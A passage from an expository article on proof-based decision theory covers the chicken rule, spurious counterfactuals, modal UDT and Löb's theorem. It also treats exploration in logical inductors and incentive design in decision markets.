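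S cannot prove Lemma 2 either, since the lemma states that certain things have no proof in S. Slepnev thought that if S is Peano arithmetic, the argument would probably work in a stronger theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. ZFC would then prove that the agent takes one box (A()=1). Peano arithmetic never proves this, because if it did, it would also prove A()≠2, and the agent would take both boxes.

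### What "best" means for this agent

In a world where everything follows from the code, it is hard to define the best action. In Slepnev's example, if the agent chooses one action, it is true that choosing another would have made Santa appear. Without a time limit or special precautions, this is also provable. The algorithm allows a definition relative to S. If S proves a utility for every action, the agent returns the action that S proves to be best. The world is still deterministic and still contains the agent, but S cannot prove which action the agent will take, so it cannot derive the conditional about Santa.

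The definition covers only cases in which every action has a provable utility. Slepnev said it was easy to write a world in which the agent gives up at step 2. He hoped that the worlds in which it doesn't give up would roughly match the "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on which action the agent returns. He had no strong argument for this. A world that rewards agents for having a particular source code is unfair, and for any decision theory one can write a world that penalizes agents for using it.

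Some less contrived problems also fall outside, such as games between different programs, where S may be unable to prove how the opponent responds to each move. A reader proposed a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that cooperates only if the agent makes the same move. Slepnev sketched an argument that his agent would give up and the opponent would defect, but withdrew it when the reader found a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein mention worlds with chance, where no single outcome is provable, and worlds with other agents that are searching for proofs about the agent.

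One could have the agent assign a utility of zero to any action without a provable utility. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would work in the cases his own could handle, but he was uncomfortable calling its choice optimal in other cases. His hesitation seems right, since zero is no more neutral here than it was as a stand-in value for an action of probability zero.

### A consistent theory for each action

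Nesov at first thought that the rule achieved something more general. If S does not refute A()=a, one can add A()=a to S as an axiom without producing a contradiction. By another of Gödel's theorems, every consistent theory of this kind has a model. If S is sound and the agent follows the chicken rule, S refutes none of the agent's actions, so each action yields a consistent theory with a model in which the agent takes that action. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov wrote that this seemed to solve a long-standing problem in counterfactual reasoning, because one could start from any formal theory that is true of the actual world and construct the worlds in which the agent acts otherwise.

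In a second comment, he found the construction less interesting than he had suspected. One can get the same result by replacing the agent in the world program with another that behaves identically but that S cannot analyse, so that S cannot refute any of its actions. But this requires finding every place where the world depends on the agent, including copies and predictors that don't look like it. Doing that already solves the difficult part of the problem, because one can then try each action in those places and see what happens. Nesov wondered whether an agent might bring about the replacement by making itself incomprehensible to S, without anyone having to find those places. He thought this could still work, but it wasn't clear how to do it from outside, for an agent one cannot alter.

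Such a theory can exist without being accurate, as the example of the forged ten-dollar bill showed for conditional expectations. In Newcomb's problem, Lemma 1 supplies the missing information, because S proves the payoff of each action directly from the code of U().

### Searching for proofs in a limited time

No computer has a halting oracle. According to a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the first versions of this agent didn't use one, and the oracle was added mainly to remove an arbitrary time limit.

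The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* searches all proofs up to a fixed length and takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility. It has no chicken clause, but it is safe for a related reason. Suppose it takes action x, and let y be some other action. If it had proved two different utilities for y, those proofs would together refute A()=y. It could then prove any utility for y, however high, so it would have taken y instead. It therefore proved at most one utility for y, and if there is an ordinary proof of y's utility, that is the one it found. This assumes that the length limit is high enough to include the combined proofs as well as the ordinary ones.

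Slepnev later complained that the limit was a magic constant, which one can't work out from the world program alone. But an agent with no limit that stops as soon as it has one value for each action may find a spurious proof first. His solution, in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), lets the agent set the limit as it goes.

1. Search for proofs of statements A()=a → U()=u until there is at least one for every action.
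2. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for a refutation of any action, and if there is one, return that action.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

Slepnev tries it on a world that yields 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. Suppose that in step 1 the agent finds a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. L is then probably greater than the length of the code of U(), because a proof must at least include the statement it proves. A search up to 10^L would easily reach the ordinary proof that action 2 yields 10, and also the proof that combines these two results to refute A()=2. The agent would therefore return 2 in step 2, although its system had proved that it doesn't. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so the agent never finds the spurious proof in step 1.

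This needed an argument because spurious proofs exist here even in a sound system. Several readers assumed they couldn't and were puzzled that an argument was needed. The agent returns 2, so a trace of its steps proves A()≠1, and hence that action 1 yields 100, or any other amount. With an oracle, the rule removes such proofs, but here it only ensures that they are too long for the agent to reach before it decides. Nesov described the agent as taking the first argument it finds about an action's value and then defending it against close competition.

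With a margin of 10^L, the agent would have to search all proofs of up to about 10^50 symbols even if L were only 50, so the algorithm is computable but far from practical. When a reader asked whether L+1 would be enough, Slepnev agreed that it should work in practice, and said that the fast-growing function was partly for "psychological reassurance" and partly to make things easier to prove. The agent can still fail in a world where the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the ordinary one, although Slepnev had not found an example. His proof also depends on the world program's source code, and may not hold for a different program that always returns the same result. He accepted this, reasoning that two worlds can return the same value and still pose different decision problems.

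### A refutation longer than the evaluation

An independently discovered form of the chicken rule, proposed in 2023, is close to the version with L+1. It draws on a trick that the logician J. Barkley Rosser used in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Rosser's sentence amounts to "for every proof of this sentence, there is a shorter proof of its negation". The agent similarly checks which of two proofs comes first. For each action, it goes through the proofs in order of length, looking for a proof that the action has some value or a proof that it won't take the action. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes it at once. If it finds a value, it finishes the proofs of that length, records the value and goes on to the next action. After the last action, it takes the one with the highest value.

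Suppose that the shortest proof of any statement of the form A()=a → U()=u has length n. Then Peano arithmetic, if consistent, has no proof of A()≠a of length n or less. If it did, the agent would find that proof during its search and return a. The search is a finite computation, so Peano arithmetic could also prove A()=a, which would be a contradiction. The proposal assumes that every action has some provable value, so that the agent doesn't get stuck on an earlier action. Unlike Slepnev's second lemma, the argument needs only consistency, because the program has no oracle and Peano arithmetic can verify every step of it.

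The agent therefore never assigns a value to an action because it has proved that it won't take that action. Any proof that relies on A()≠a contains a proof of A()≠a, so it is longer than n, and the agent has already recorded a value for the action before it reaches proofs of that length. This rules out the five-and-ten derivation, in which the agent values the ten at 0 because it has proved that it won't take the ten.

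The agent could still accept a bad value that doesn't rest on a refutation. Suppose there were a 1,000-symbol proof of this kind that the ten pays nothing, while the ordinary proof that it pays 10 took 1,200 symbols. Together they would refute A()=ten, but only in a proof of more than 2,200 symbols, and the agent would have stopped searching at 1,000. The proposal allows for a further search of, say, 100 symbols, which would be too short to find the refutation, though Slepnev's margin would be large enough.

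A reader commenting on *A model of UDT without proof limits* asked whether anyone knew of spurious proofs that do not begin by refuting the action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which argues against a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, provides an example. Its agent returns 1 if Peano arithmetic proves A()=1 → U()=10, and otherwise returns 2. Action 2 yields a utility of 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Nearly everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so would expect action 1 to yield 10.

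Yet Peano arithmetic has a short proof that A()=1 implies U()=0. Suppose A()=1. Then, by the agent's code, Peano arithmetic proves A()=1 → U()=10. It can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves A()=1, and therefore U()=10 and its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is then inconsistent, and U()=0. The argument does not refute A()=1, and Peano arithmetic never refutes it, because that would also amount to proving its own consistency. The post concludes that we should trust the intuition that U()=0 is not a real consequence of A()=1, however short the proof. A longer search would not correct the mistake, since Peano arithmetic, if consistent, has no proof that A()=1 implies U()=10.

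## Search order and provability logic: the rule without a separate clause

In the five-and-ten derivation, the agent takes the worse bill because of the order in which it tries possible values. Benson-Tilsen works out which search orders are good enough without a chicken clause.

For each action, the agent in that derivation has a list of all the possible utilities and stores the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest stored utility, breaking ties in favor of the action with the highest number.

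The model rests on two assumptions about the world. First, the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, as in Slepnev's "fair" problems, so every action has a true utility, even if this agent never takes it. Second, the world is transparent, meaning that for each action, Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes it, the utility is that action's true utility.

### Two candidates for each action

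Under these assumptions, the agent stores either an action's true utility or the first utility on the action's list. Suppose the list for the ten-dollar bill is 0, 3, 10. The agent cannot store 3, because a proof of the conditional with 3, together with the proof of the true conditional, with 10, would refute A()=ten. The conditional with 0 would then be provable as well, and the agent would have stopped at 0.

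To predict the agent, one therefore needs only two numbers for each action, its true utility and the value tested first. Benson-Tilsen compares actions by these numbers. Action b *dominates* action a if b's true utility and b's first-tested value are both higher than a's first-tested value. (If two values are equal, the one belonging to the higher-numbered action counts as higher.)

The agent never takes a dominated action. Suppose that b dominates a and that Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take a. The agent then stores the first value it tests for a. Both of the values it might store for b are higher, so it does not take a. Peano arithmetic can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent does not take a, then the agent does not take a". By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take a.

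An action is *safe* if it dominates every truly better action and no truly worse action dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one safe action and that the agent takes it. If there are only two actions, the agent takes the better one unless the worse one dominates it.

The agent takes the worse action, w, only if w dominates the better one. Suppose the agent takes w. A sound system does not refute an action that the agent takes, so the agent has stored w's true utility. It must have stored the first-tested value for the better action, and that value must be lower than w's true utility, since otherwise the agent would not have taken w. Domination also requires w's first-tested value to be higher than the better action's. This must hold too, because if w's value were lower, a refutation of w would make the agent store that value and reject w, so by Löb's theorem such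 a refutation would exist.

The table applies this to the five-and-ten problem, with 0, 5 and 10 as the possible utilities.

| First value tested for the five | First value tested for the ten | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | five |
| 10 | 0 | five |
| 0 | 5 | ten |
| 10 | 10 | ten |

The first row shows the order used in the five-and-ten derivation. The five's true utility and its first-tested value are both 5, which is more than 0, so the five dominates the ten. In the last row, the five's true utility of 5 is less than 10, so the five does not dominate the ten, and the agent takes the ten.

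The agent also takes the ten in the third row, but only because the better bill happens to have the higher first value. If we swapped the two bills' payoffs and left the lists unchanged, the agent would take the worse bill.

### The only order that always works

A designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance needs lists that work for any payoffs. Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that every list must start with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol for infinity if there is no highest utility.

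Let a be the action with the lowest first-tested value, and suppose some possible utility y is higher than that value. Another action, b, might have y as its true utility. Since b's first-tested value is also higher than a's, b dominates a, and the agent never takes a. But a's true utility might be higher than y, and then the agent has missed the best action. So no possible utility can be higher than the lowest first-tested value.

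The last step needs a possible utility above y, which may not exist if the list of utilities is finite. In one small exception, with two actions and the utilities 0, 5 and 10, an agent that tests 10 first for action 1 and 5 first for action 2 also always does best, because ties go to action 2. The argument has no such gap if there is no highest utility.

An agent that tests the highest utility first follows the chicken rule in another form, since it would give the highest possible value to any action it proved it wouldn't take. The paper's abstract, reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), therefore describes playing chicken as the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour "for this class of simple agents".

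That class is narrow, but later in 2014 Benson-Tilsen published a more general argument that dropped the assumption about search order. The agent may ask the oracle any questions of the form "does taking a provably imply utility u?" and use the answers in any way, as long as it would reach a decision whatever the answers were. Suppose the agent would not take some action a on learning that a is provably not taken. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent doesn't take a. The agent then doesn't take a, even if the world is changed so that a yields more utility than any other action. An agent that does best in every simple world must therefore be ready to play chicken with each of its actions. The argument doesn't extend to worlds with several such agents, where it may be impossible to prove what any action leads to.

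### Modal UDT

Slepnev had meanwhile found a setting in which the agent needs neither an oracle nor a chicken clause. It uses provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a modal logic for investigating what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. *A primer on provability logic* (2014) defines its language as propositional logic ("and", "or" and "not") with an added operator □ for "provable". Provability logic is much weaker than full arithmetic, but a program can decide whether any given formula is one of its theorems, which no program can do for Peano arithmetic. A computer can therefore work out what the agent does in any decision problem that can be written in this language.

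In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (dated 2017 on the forum, though the discussion under it began in 2014), cousin_it starts with an agent that can either do a or not. The agent wants a sentence o to be true, and o may depend on what the agent does. It does a if and only if □(a → o), that is, if and only if it is provable that doing a implies o.

Suppose that o is a. Then a → o is a tautology, so the agent does a and gets what it wants. Now suppose that o is "not a". The agent does a if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing a implies not doing a, which is equivalent to proving that the agent does not do a. The agent therefore follows the chicken rule without a separate clause for it. By Gödel's second theorem, such a proof exists only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Assuming that it is consistent, the agent does not do a, and again gets what it wants.

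The general version, which became known as modal UDT, allows any finite number of actions and outcomes:

1. Start with the best outcome and go through the actions in a fixed order. If it is provable that taking an action implies this outcome, take that action and stop.
2. If no action provably implies the best outcome, do the same for the second-best outcome, and so on down to the worst.
3. If there is no proof for any outcome, take a default action.

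If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that taking the action implies the best outcome. The agent then finds a proof during its first pass and takes that action, unless an action earlier in the order also provably implies the best outcome. This implicit chicken rule comes from testing every action for the best outcome before testing for any other outcome, as Benson-Tilsen's corollary requires.

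Slepnev's 2011 agent needed an explicit clause because it searched for only one utility for each action, so it could stop at a spurious low value without finding that a high one was also provable. In the comments under cousin_it's post, Fallenstein guessed that the implicit version hadn't been obvious at the time. Fallenstein recalled learning of it from Will Sawin, who, as far as Fallenstein remembered, had credited it to Slepnev.

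Both inventors of the rule have since said that this kind of agent doesn't need it. Slepnev wrote in December 2018 that "we figured out sometime later that the chicken rule isn't needed". In February 2023, responding to the proposal based on Rosser's trick, Nesov said that the rule had dealt with spurious counterfactuals in the 2011 agent but was unnecessary in provability logic. They are right that the agent doesn't need a separate clause, but without one it would still respond to a proof that it won't take some action much as it would with the clause. Demski made this point about a related agent that searches for a limited time and takes the action with the highest utility it has proved. If that agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove arbitrarily high utilities for that action, which gives it a reason to take it.

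Slepnev added in 2018 that modal UDT could not be developed further, because our world looks less like a formula of provability logic than like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. He also considered it a theory for a single player, because two such agents in the same world would be unpredictable to each other, and neither would find enough proofs to choose an action.

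### Harmless spurious proofs

The explicit clause ensures that a sound system never proves that the agent won't take a particular action, whereas the implicit rule allows such proofs for some actions. Slepnev at first claimed in his post that spurious implications were unprovable for an agent using the implicit rule. Fallenstein corrected him with a version of the five-and-ten problem in which taking the ten comes first in the order of actions.

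The agent first checks whether taking the ten provably implies getting 10 dollars. It does, so the agent takes the ten and stops. Peano arithmetic can verify these steps, so it proves that the agent takes the ten and hence that it doesn't take the five. It therefore also proves "If the agent takes the five, it gets 10 dollars." This spurious counterfactual is harmless because the agent already has the best outcome.

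If the five comes first in the search order, a sound system doesn't prove that the agent won't take it, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking the five. The agent finds no proof that the five yields 10 dollars, so it goes on to the ten and takes it.

Fallenstein's corrected claim was that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take some action, it also proves that taking that action implies the best outcome. The search therefore ends in the first pass, with either that action or another that provably implies the best outcome. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the agent gets that outcome. Slepnev accepted the correction. Another commenter concluded that it is enough to eliminate the "malignant" spurious counterfactuals.

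### When modal UDT does best

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT gets the best attainable outcome in a large class of problems if one chooses its axioms to suit the problem. These problems are *provably extensional*, meaning one can prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that no agent can do better than modal UDT does when it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic with φ as an extra axiom. In *Third-person counterfactuals* (2015), Fallenstein recalls that the first version of the theorem came as a surprise during a two-day visit by Kenny Easwaran.

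The simplest choice of φ is a list of which outcome each action leads to. Suppose the best outcome that any agent can attain is the second on the agent's ranking. On its first pass, the agent finds no proof that any action implies the top outcome. If it did, it would take that action and, since the extended system is sound, get an outcome that no agent can attain. On the second pass, the agent uses φ to prove that an action implies the second outcome, and takes that action.

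This choice of φ gives the agent the table of payoffs, which makes the theorem look rather trivial. But Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that φ need not mention the problem at all. It can be the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the stronger axiom that Peano arithmetic plus the first axiom is consistent, and so on. For any given problem, some axiom in this series is strong enough. Fallenstein also checked that the theorem should hold for a version of the agent with an explicit chicken step.

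However, one can't fix the axioms once and for all, because of what Fallenstein calls "evil" decision problems, an idea due to a forum user called drnickbone. Given any decision theory T, one can write a problem that calculates what T would choose in that same problem. Any agent that makes T's choice, including T itself, gets the second-best outcome, while any agent that chooses differently gets the best, even if it is a trivial program that always returns the same action. The problem is extensional, because the outcome depends only on the action.

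Therefore, no single theory of this kind is optimal in every extensional problem. This is compatible with Fallenstein's theorem, because changing φ changes the agent. The evil problem for modal UDT with the axioms of Peano arithmetic penalizes the action that version takes. A version with stronger axioms can prove what that action is and take a different one, but it has an evil problem of its own.

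The theorem also doesn't cover worlds that depend on what is *provable* about the agent. Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff give a pair of such worlds. In one, the agent gets a good outcome if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it takes action *a*; in the other, if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does not take *a*. A program that always takes *a* succeeds in the first world, and one that never takes *a* succeeds in the second. But no agent that bases its choice only on which sentences are provable can succeed in both.

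If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent does a in one world and not in the other. It can prove that if it were inconsistent, all the agent's questions would have the answer yes in both worlds, so the agent would do the same thing in both. If it also proved that the agent does a in only one of them, it would have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent.

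### A problem in which the implicit rule misleads the agent

Fallenstein found a problem of this sort in which the chicken rule itself makes modal UDT fail. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 0 if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take it, and 10 otherwise.

Modal UDT, using the axioms of Peano arithmetic, takes action 2, even though action 1 looks clearly better. If an agent takes action 1 and Peano arithmetic is sound, there is no proof that the agent doesn't take action 1, so it gets 10. For example, a program that always returns 1 gets 10.

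Let C be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then it is provable that it does not take action 1". One can prove C in Peano arithmetic as follows.

1. It is provable that taking action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent tries the payoffs in the order 10, 5, 0, so its search ends at 5 at the latest.
2. The agent therefore takes action 1 only if it is provable that action 1 implies a payoff of 10, or provable that it implies a payoff of 5.
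3. Suppose that C is provable. Then, by the rules of the problem, it is also provable that taking action 1 implies a payoff of 0.
4. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. By step 2, it is provable that action 1 implies a payoff of 10 or provable that it implies a payoff of 5. Either result, combined with step 3, yields a proof that the agent does not take action 1.
5. So if C is provable, C is true.
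6. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

C is true because it is provable in a sound system. So if the agent took action 1, there would be a proof that it doesn't, and the system would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

In effect, modal UDT judges an action by what happens in the models of Peano arithmetic in which the agent takes it. The chicken rule is supposed to ensure that such models exist for every action that matters. Here the models in which the agent takes action 1 are all nonstandard, and in all of them the sentence "it is provable that the agent does not take action 1" is true. The agent takes action 1 in these models only because it is playing chicken. The problem gives no reward for action 1 in exactly those circumstances, so the agent concludes that action 1 brings no reward. The forged ten-dollar bill misled the agent that uses probabilities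 in a similar way, since that agent expected to take the ten mostly when it was worthless.

The error is also hard to detect from outside. Under the criterion proposed in *Third-person counterfactuals*, one may say that an action would have led to an outcome if Peano arithmetic proves that the action implies the outcome and does not refute the action. If Peano arithmetic refutes the action or proves no outcome for it, the criterion gives no answer. Fallenstein calls a problem "fully informative" if the criterion gives an answer for every action, and shows that modal UDT then takes the best action according to those answers.

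One problem rewards action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. The agent can't prove what either action leads to, so it takes its default action, which may be the wrong one. The criterion doesn't identify a correct action here, so an observer at least knows not to expect a good choice. The problem whose payoffs are 10, 5 and 0 is fully informative. Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 implies a payoff of 0 and does not refute action 1, so by this criterion the agent was right to take action 2.

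Fallenstein considered whether this failure matters, given that every agent already fails in its own evil problem. An evil problem calculates what the agent chooses, so it would still penalize the agent if it had chosen differently, and it's reasonable to say that the agent could not have done better. In this case, however, it seems that the agent would have received 10 if it had taken action 1, and the proof-based account of counterfactuals gives the wrong answer.

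Stronger axioms help only with this particular problem. Suppose the agent may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent does not take action 1, the agent's first test would succeed and it would take action 1. Peano arithmetic could prove this as well, so it would be inconsistent. The agent can therefore prove that no such refutation exists, and hence that action 1 yields 10, so it takes action 1. But if the problem is rewritten so that the payoff depends on what the stronger system proves, the same derivation leads the stronger agent to take action 2.

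## Actions of small probability: thresholds and exploration

Any positive probability is enough for an agent that calculates exactly and can prove what utility each action yields. A real program only approximates its probabilities, so it matters how small P(A=a) is.

### Dividing by a small number

In EDT's formula for the value of the ten-dollar bill, the correct numerator is 10 × P(A=10). Suppose the agent underestimates this numerator by 0.001.

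| P(A=10) | Correct numerator | Agent's numerator | Agent's value for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.999 | 9.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.01, the error of 0.001 becomes an error of 0.1, which is harmless. At 0.0001, it becomes an error of 10, and the ten-dollar bill looks worthless. If the agent values the five correctly, it takes the five whenever P(A=10) is below 0.0002, because the error then exceeds the 5-dollar difference between the bills.

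*Musings on Exploration*, a post that argues against building exploration into agents, cites a general theorem about efficient algorithms that estimate quantities too hard to compute exactly. According to the theorem, dividing one good estimate by another gives a good estimate of a conditional expectation, but the error grows as the condition becomes less probable.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

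In *Troll Bridge*, Demski sets out four rules that lead by small steps from the chicken rule to random exploration.

1. If the agent proves that it will not take a, it takes a.
2. If P(A=a) = 0, it takes a.
3. If P(A=a) is less than a small number ε (epsilon), it takes a. Demski calls this "epsilon-chicken".
4. With probability ε, it takes a at random. This is epsilon-exploration.

An agent that takes any action it proves it won't take keeps every action compatible with its theory, so it can reason about each one without contradiction. If the agent instead takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, EDT's formula gives every action a value, but neither rule makes that value accurate.

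Epsilon-chicken treats an action with probability below ε as if its value were undefined. Whenever the agent compares values, every action has a probability of at least ε, so an error in the numerator is multiplied by at most 1/ε. The agent also takes each action occasionally and can learn its value from experience.

If an agent prefers the ten and would take the five only because of the threshold, it takes the five if and only if P(A=5) is less than ε. This condition has the same form as the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", for which a logical inductor's probability converges on the threshold. P(A=5) therefore settles near ε, sometimes slightly below it and sometimes slightly above, and the agent takes the five on roughly a fraction ε of occasions. The agent cannot predict which ones, so its own probabilities act as a source of randomness.

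Epsilon-exploration gets its randomness from an outside source, such as a coin. It gives the same kind of experience and also works for agents that have no beliefs about themselves. Demski notes that a typical reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards without logical reasoning, has no use for a chicken rule but still needs to explore.

Unlike a sound reasoner with the original rule, an agent with either epsilon rule repeatedly takes inferior actions, and a designer needs a good reason to accept that.

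### A bet that never comes due

Scott Garrabrant gave such a reason with a version of the five-and-ten problem for logical inductors. *Logical Induction* describes these algorithms as markets. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the inductor's probability for the sentence on that day. A separate process slowly proves theorems, while programs called traders buy and sell shares. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

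This condition implies, for example, that if nobody has a quick way to compute distant digits of π, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular one is a 7. Otherwise a trader could profit forever from the mispriced shares. But the paper's algorithm doesn't make decisions, so an agent built on it also needs a rule for choosing actions.

Garrabrant's agent faces the five-and-ten problem over and over. On day n it reads the market's expected utility conditional on taking each bill. It takes the five if the five's value is higher, and otherwise takes the ten. There is a logical inductor with which the agent takes the five forever, instead of learning to take the ten as one would hope.

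In this market, a single trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that are voided and refunded if their condition turns out false. It uses these to push the value of the five to about 5 dollars and the value of the ten to about zero. The agent then takes the five. The trader's bets about the five were accurate and its bets about the ten are void, so it has lost nothing and can do the same the next day.

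The price of the ten is far too low, but no other trader can profit from it. A trader that buys the conditional contract on the ten for almost nothing would receive 10 dollars if the agent took the ten. The agent never does, so the trader only gets its stake back. A market can therefore satisfy the definition of a logical inductor while permanently mispricing an action the agent never takes.

The low estimate of the ten is self-fulfilling, as in the five-and-ten derivation, but here it arises without Löb's theorem. This example has an easier solution. The payoff of the ten follows from the code of the world program, so a market that gave probability 1 to every statement already proved, and kept its prices consistent with simple logic, would value the ten correctly. The construction matters when the agent cannot prove the payoffs and has to learn them from experience.

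It is also unclear how likely such a trader is to arise. Logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so theorists tend to consider the worst case, which here is a rich trader that bets only to mislead the agent.

### How exploration ruins the trader

Suppose the agent follows epsilon-chicken before it compares values. If it assigns a probability below ε to taking either bill, it takes that bill. The trader's bets about the ten are then sometimes settled.

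Let ε be 0.01, and suppose that holding the ten's value near zero costs the trader 50 dollars each time the agent takes the ten. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent takes the ten about 100 times and the trader loses about 5,000 dollars. The trader eventually runs out of money, however much it started with. Other traders can then bring the ten's value up to 10 dollars, and the agent takes the ten in all but about 1 percent of rounds.

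The misleading trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten. Otherwise its bet is void, however probable it seemed beforehand that the agent would take the ten. Changing only the agent's beliefs is therefore not enough, though it would cost less. Added traders could bet on every action so that the market always gives each one a probability of at least ε, but an agent that still takes whichever bill looks better may never take the ten.

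According to a comment under *What Would I Do?*, a logical inductor has to actually fail sometimes to prevent spurious counterfactuals. People seem to need fewer failures. They can work out what would happen if they did something they have never done, because they assume that the world follows simple rules. Logic alone does not justify this assumption. As the comment points out, the universe might be set up to reward you for diving into a sewer, and you'd never find out.

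### Decision markets

Economists and computer scientists have encountered the problem of void bets in markets with human traders. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, examines Robin Hanson's proposal for using markets to make decisions. The decision maker opens a market for each available action, where experts predict what will happen if that action is taken. The decision maker then chooses the action with the best forecast and voids the other markets.

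In their example, a manager has to hire one of two developers. The markets put the chance of finishing on time at 60 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. An expert thinks the correct figures are 70 and 80. If the expert reports this, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right and the market for A is void. If the expert instead pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's figure below 70, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert can expect a reward for improving the forecast for A.

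The remedy has to make an honest forecast better for the expert than any other forecast. Chen and colleagues proved that some payment scheme achieves this if and only if the decision maker gives every action a positive probability, whatever the forecasts are. Suppose instead that one action has no chance of being chosen, and two experts disagree only about that action. No possible outcome can distinguish their two forecasts, so the experts agree on the expected payment for submitting each one. No payment scheme can then give both experts a strict reason to be honest.

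When every action has a positive probability, one can divide an ordinary reward for accuracy by the probability of the action taken. If an action with a probability of 0.01 is taken, the reward is multiplied by 100. The action has a 1 in 100 chance of being taken, so the two factors cancel, and the expert has nothing to gain from influencing the decision.

Dividing by P(A=a) magnifies errors in EDT's formula. Here it corrects the experts' incentives, but small probabilities again cause a problem, because there is no limit to what the decision maker might have to pay if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero. This scheme gives experts an incentive to make every forecast honest, whereas a logical inductor only needs a trader that keeps misleading the agent to run out of money eventually.

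In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out that a decision maker who must randomize cannot always act on what it learns from the forecasts. It can avoid randomizing by asking a single expert to recommend an action instead of forecasting the result of each. They show that suitable payments lead the expert to recommend the best action for a broad class of decision-maker preferences, including maximizing expected value. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also looks for a way to keep the decision maker from having to choose actions that are forecast to turn out badly.

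### What exploration costs

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that takes the five with probability ε loses an average of 5ε dollars per round. With ε at 0.01, the loss is 5 cents per round, or 500 dollars over 10,000 rounds. The average loss per round never shrinks, because the agent keeps exploring long after it has learned what both bills are worth. The problem gets worse with more actions. If there are twenty, and the agent takes each at random with probability 0.01, it takes an action other than the best one in 19 per cent of rounds.

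If the agent also has a third option that costs a million dollars, exploring it with ε at 0.01 costs an average of 10,000 dollars per round, far more than the ten-dollar bill can offset. Reducing that average to one cent requires an ε of one in a hundred million. But the agent's estimates then become unreliable again, because an error of 0.001 in the numerator could become an error of 100,000 dollars in the value of an action.

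A good average result is not reassuring if the harm is permanent. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 per round has a 63 per cent chance of taking it within 1,000 rounds and over 99 per cent within 5,000. *Musings on Exploration* lists three actions that nobody should try for the sake of learning: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random characters.

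According to the post, an agent should explore only when it expects to gain more from the knowledge than it loses by exploring, and an agent with a fixed exploration rule would probably remove the rule from its own code as it became more capable. The post's model is AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans ahead. AIXI estimates that following its plan is better than adding random exploration to it.

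The usual setup for logical inductors cannot represent this reasoning, because it scores each round separately. An agent has reason to give up a little now to choose better later only if it cares about its total score across rounds. Exploration is therefore more natural in a casino with many slot machines, where later gains make up for early losses, than in a choice the agent makes only once. In the one-time choice, it serves only to give the untaken actions sensible values.

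According to the post, AIXI still has the original problem. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that a bad choice of initial probabilities can make AIXI almost certain that any departure from a particular series of actions leads to hell. It then never departs from the series and so never learns otherwise, much like the agent that always takes the five. The post's preferred remedy is for the agent to ask a human whenever it suspects a trap.

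Two replies under the post defend exploration. In one, the commenter doubts that an agent would remove the rule if it could recognize the rule's purpose. An agent using the chicken rule, for example, could see that without the rule it would lose the ability to reason about actions it doesn't take. In the other, the commenter notes that a logical inductor can learn from the exploration of similar but simpler agents. A mind of size 10^1000 can simulate one of size 10^999 facing the same choice to see what happens, so only a few agents in the whole series would cause a disaster by exploring. The original poster answered that this makes learning faster than it first appears, but does not make any agent explore less.

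### A reward for being predicted

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from exploration. In a second problem of Garrabrant's, the agent receives the face value of the bill it takes, plus 100 dollars times the probability that its own logical inductor assigned to its taking the five. This resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has exactly the same beliefs as the agent.

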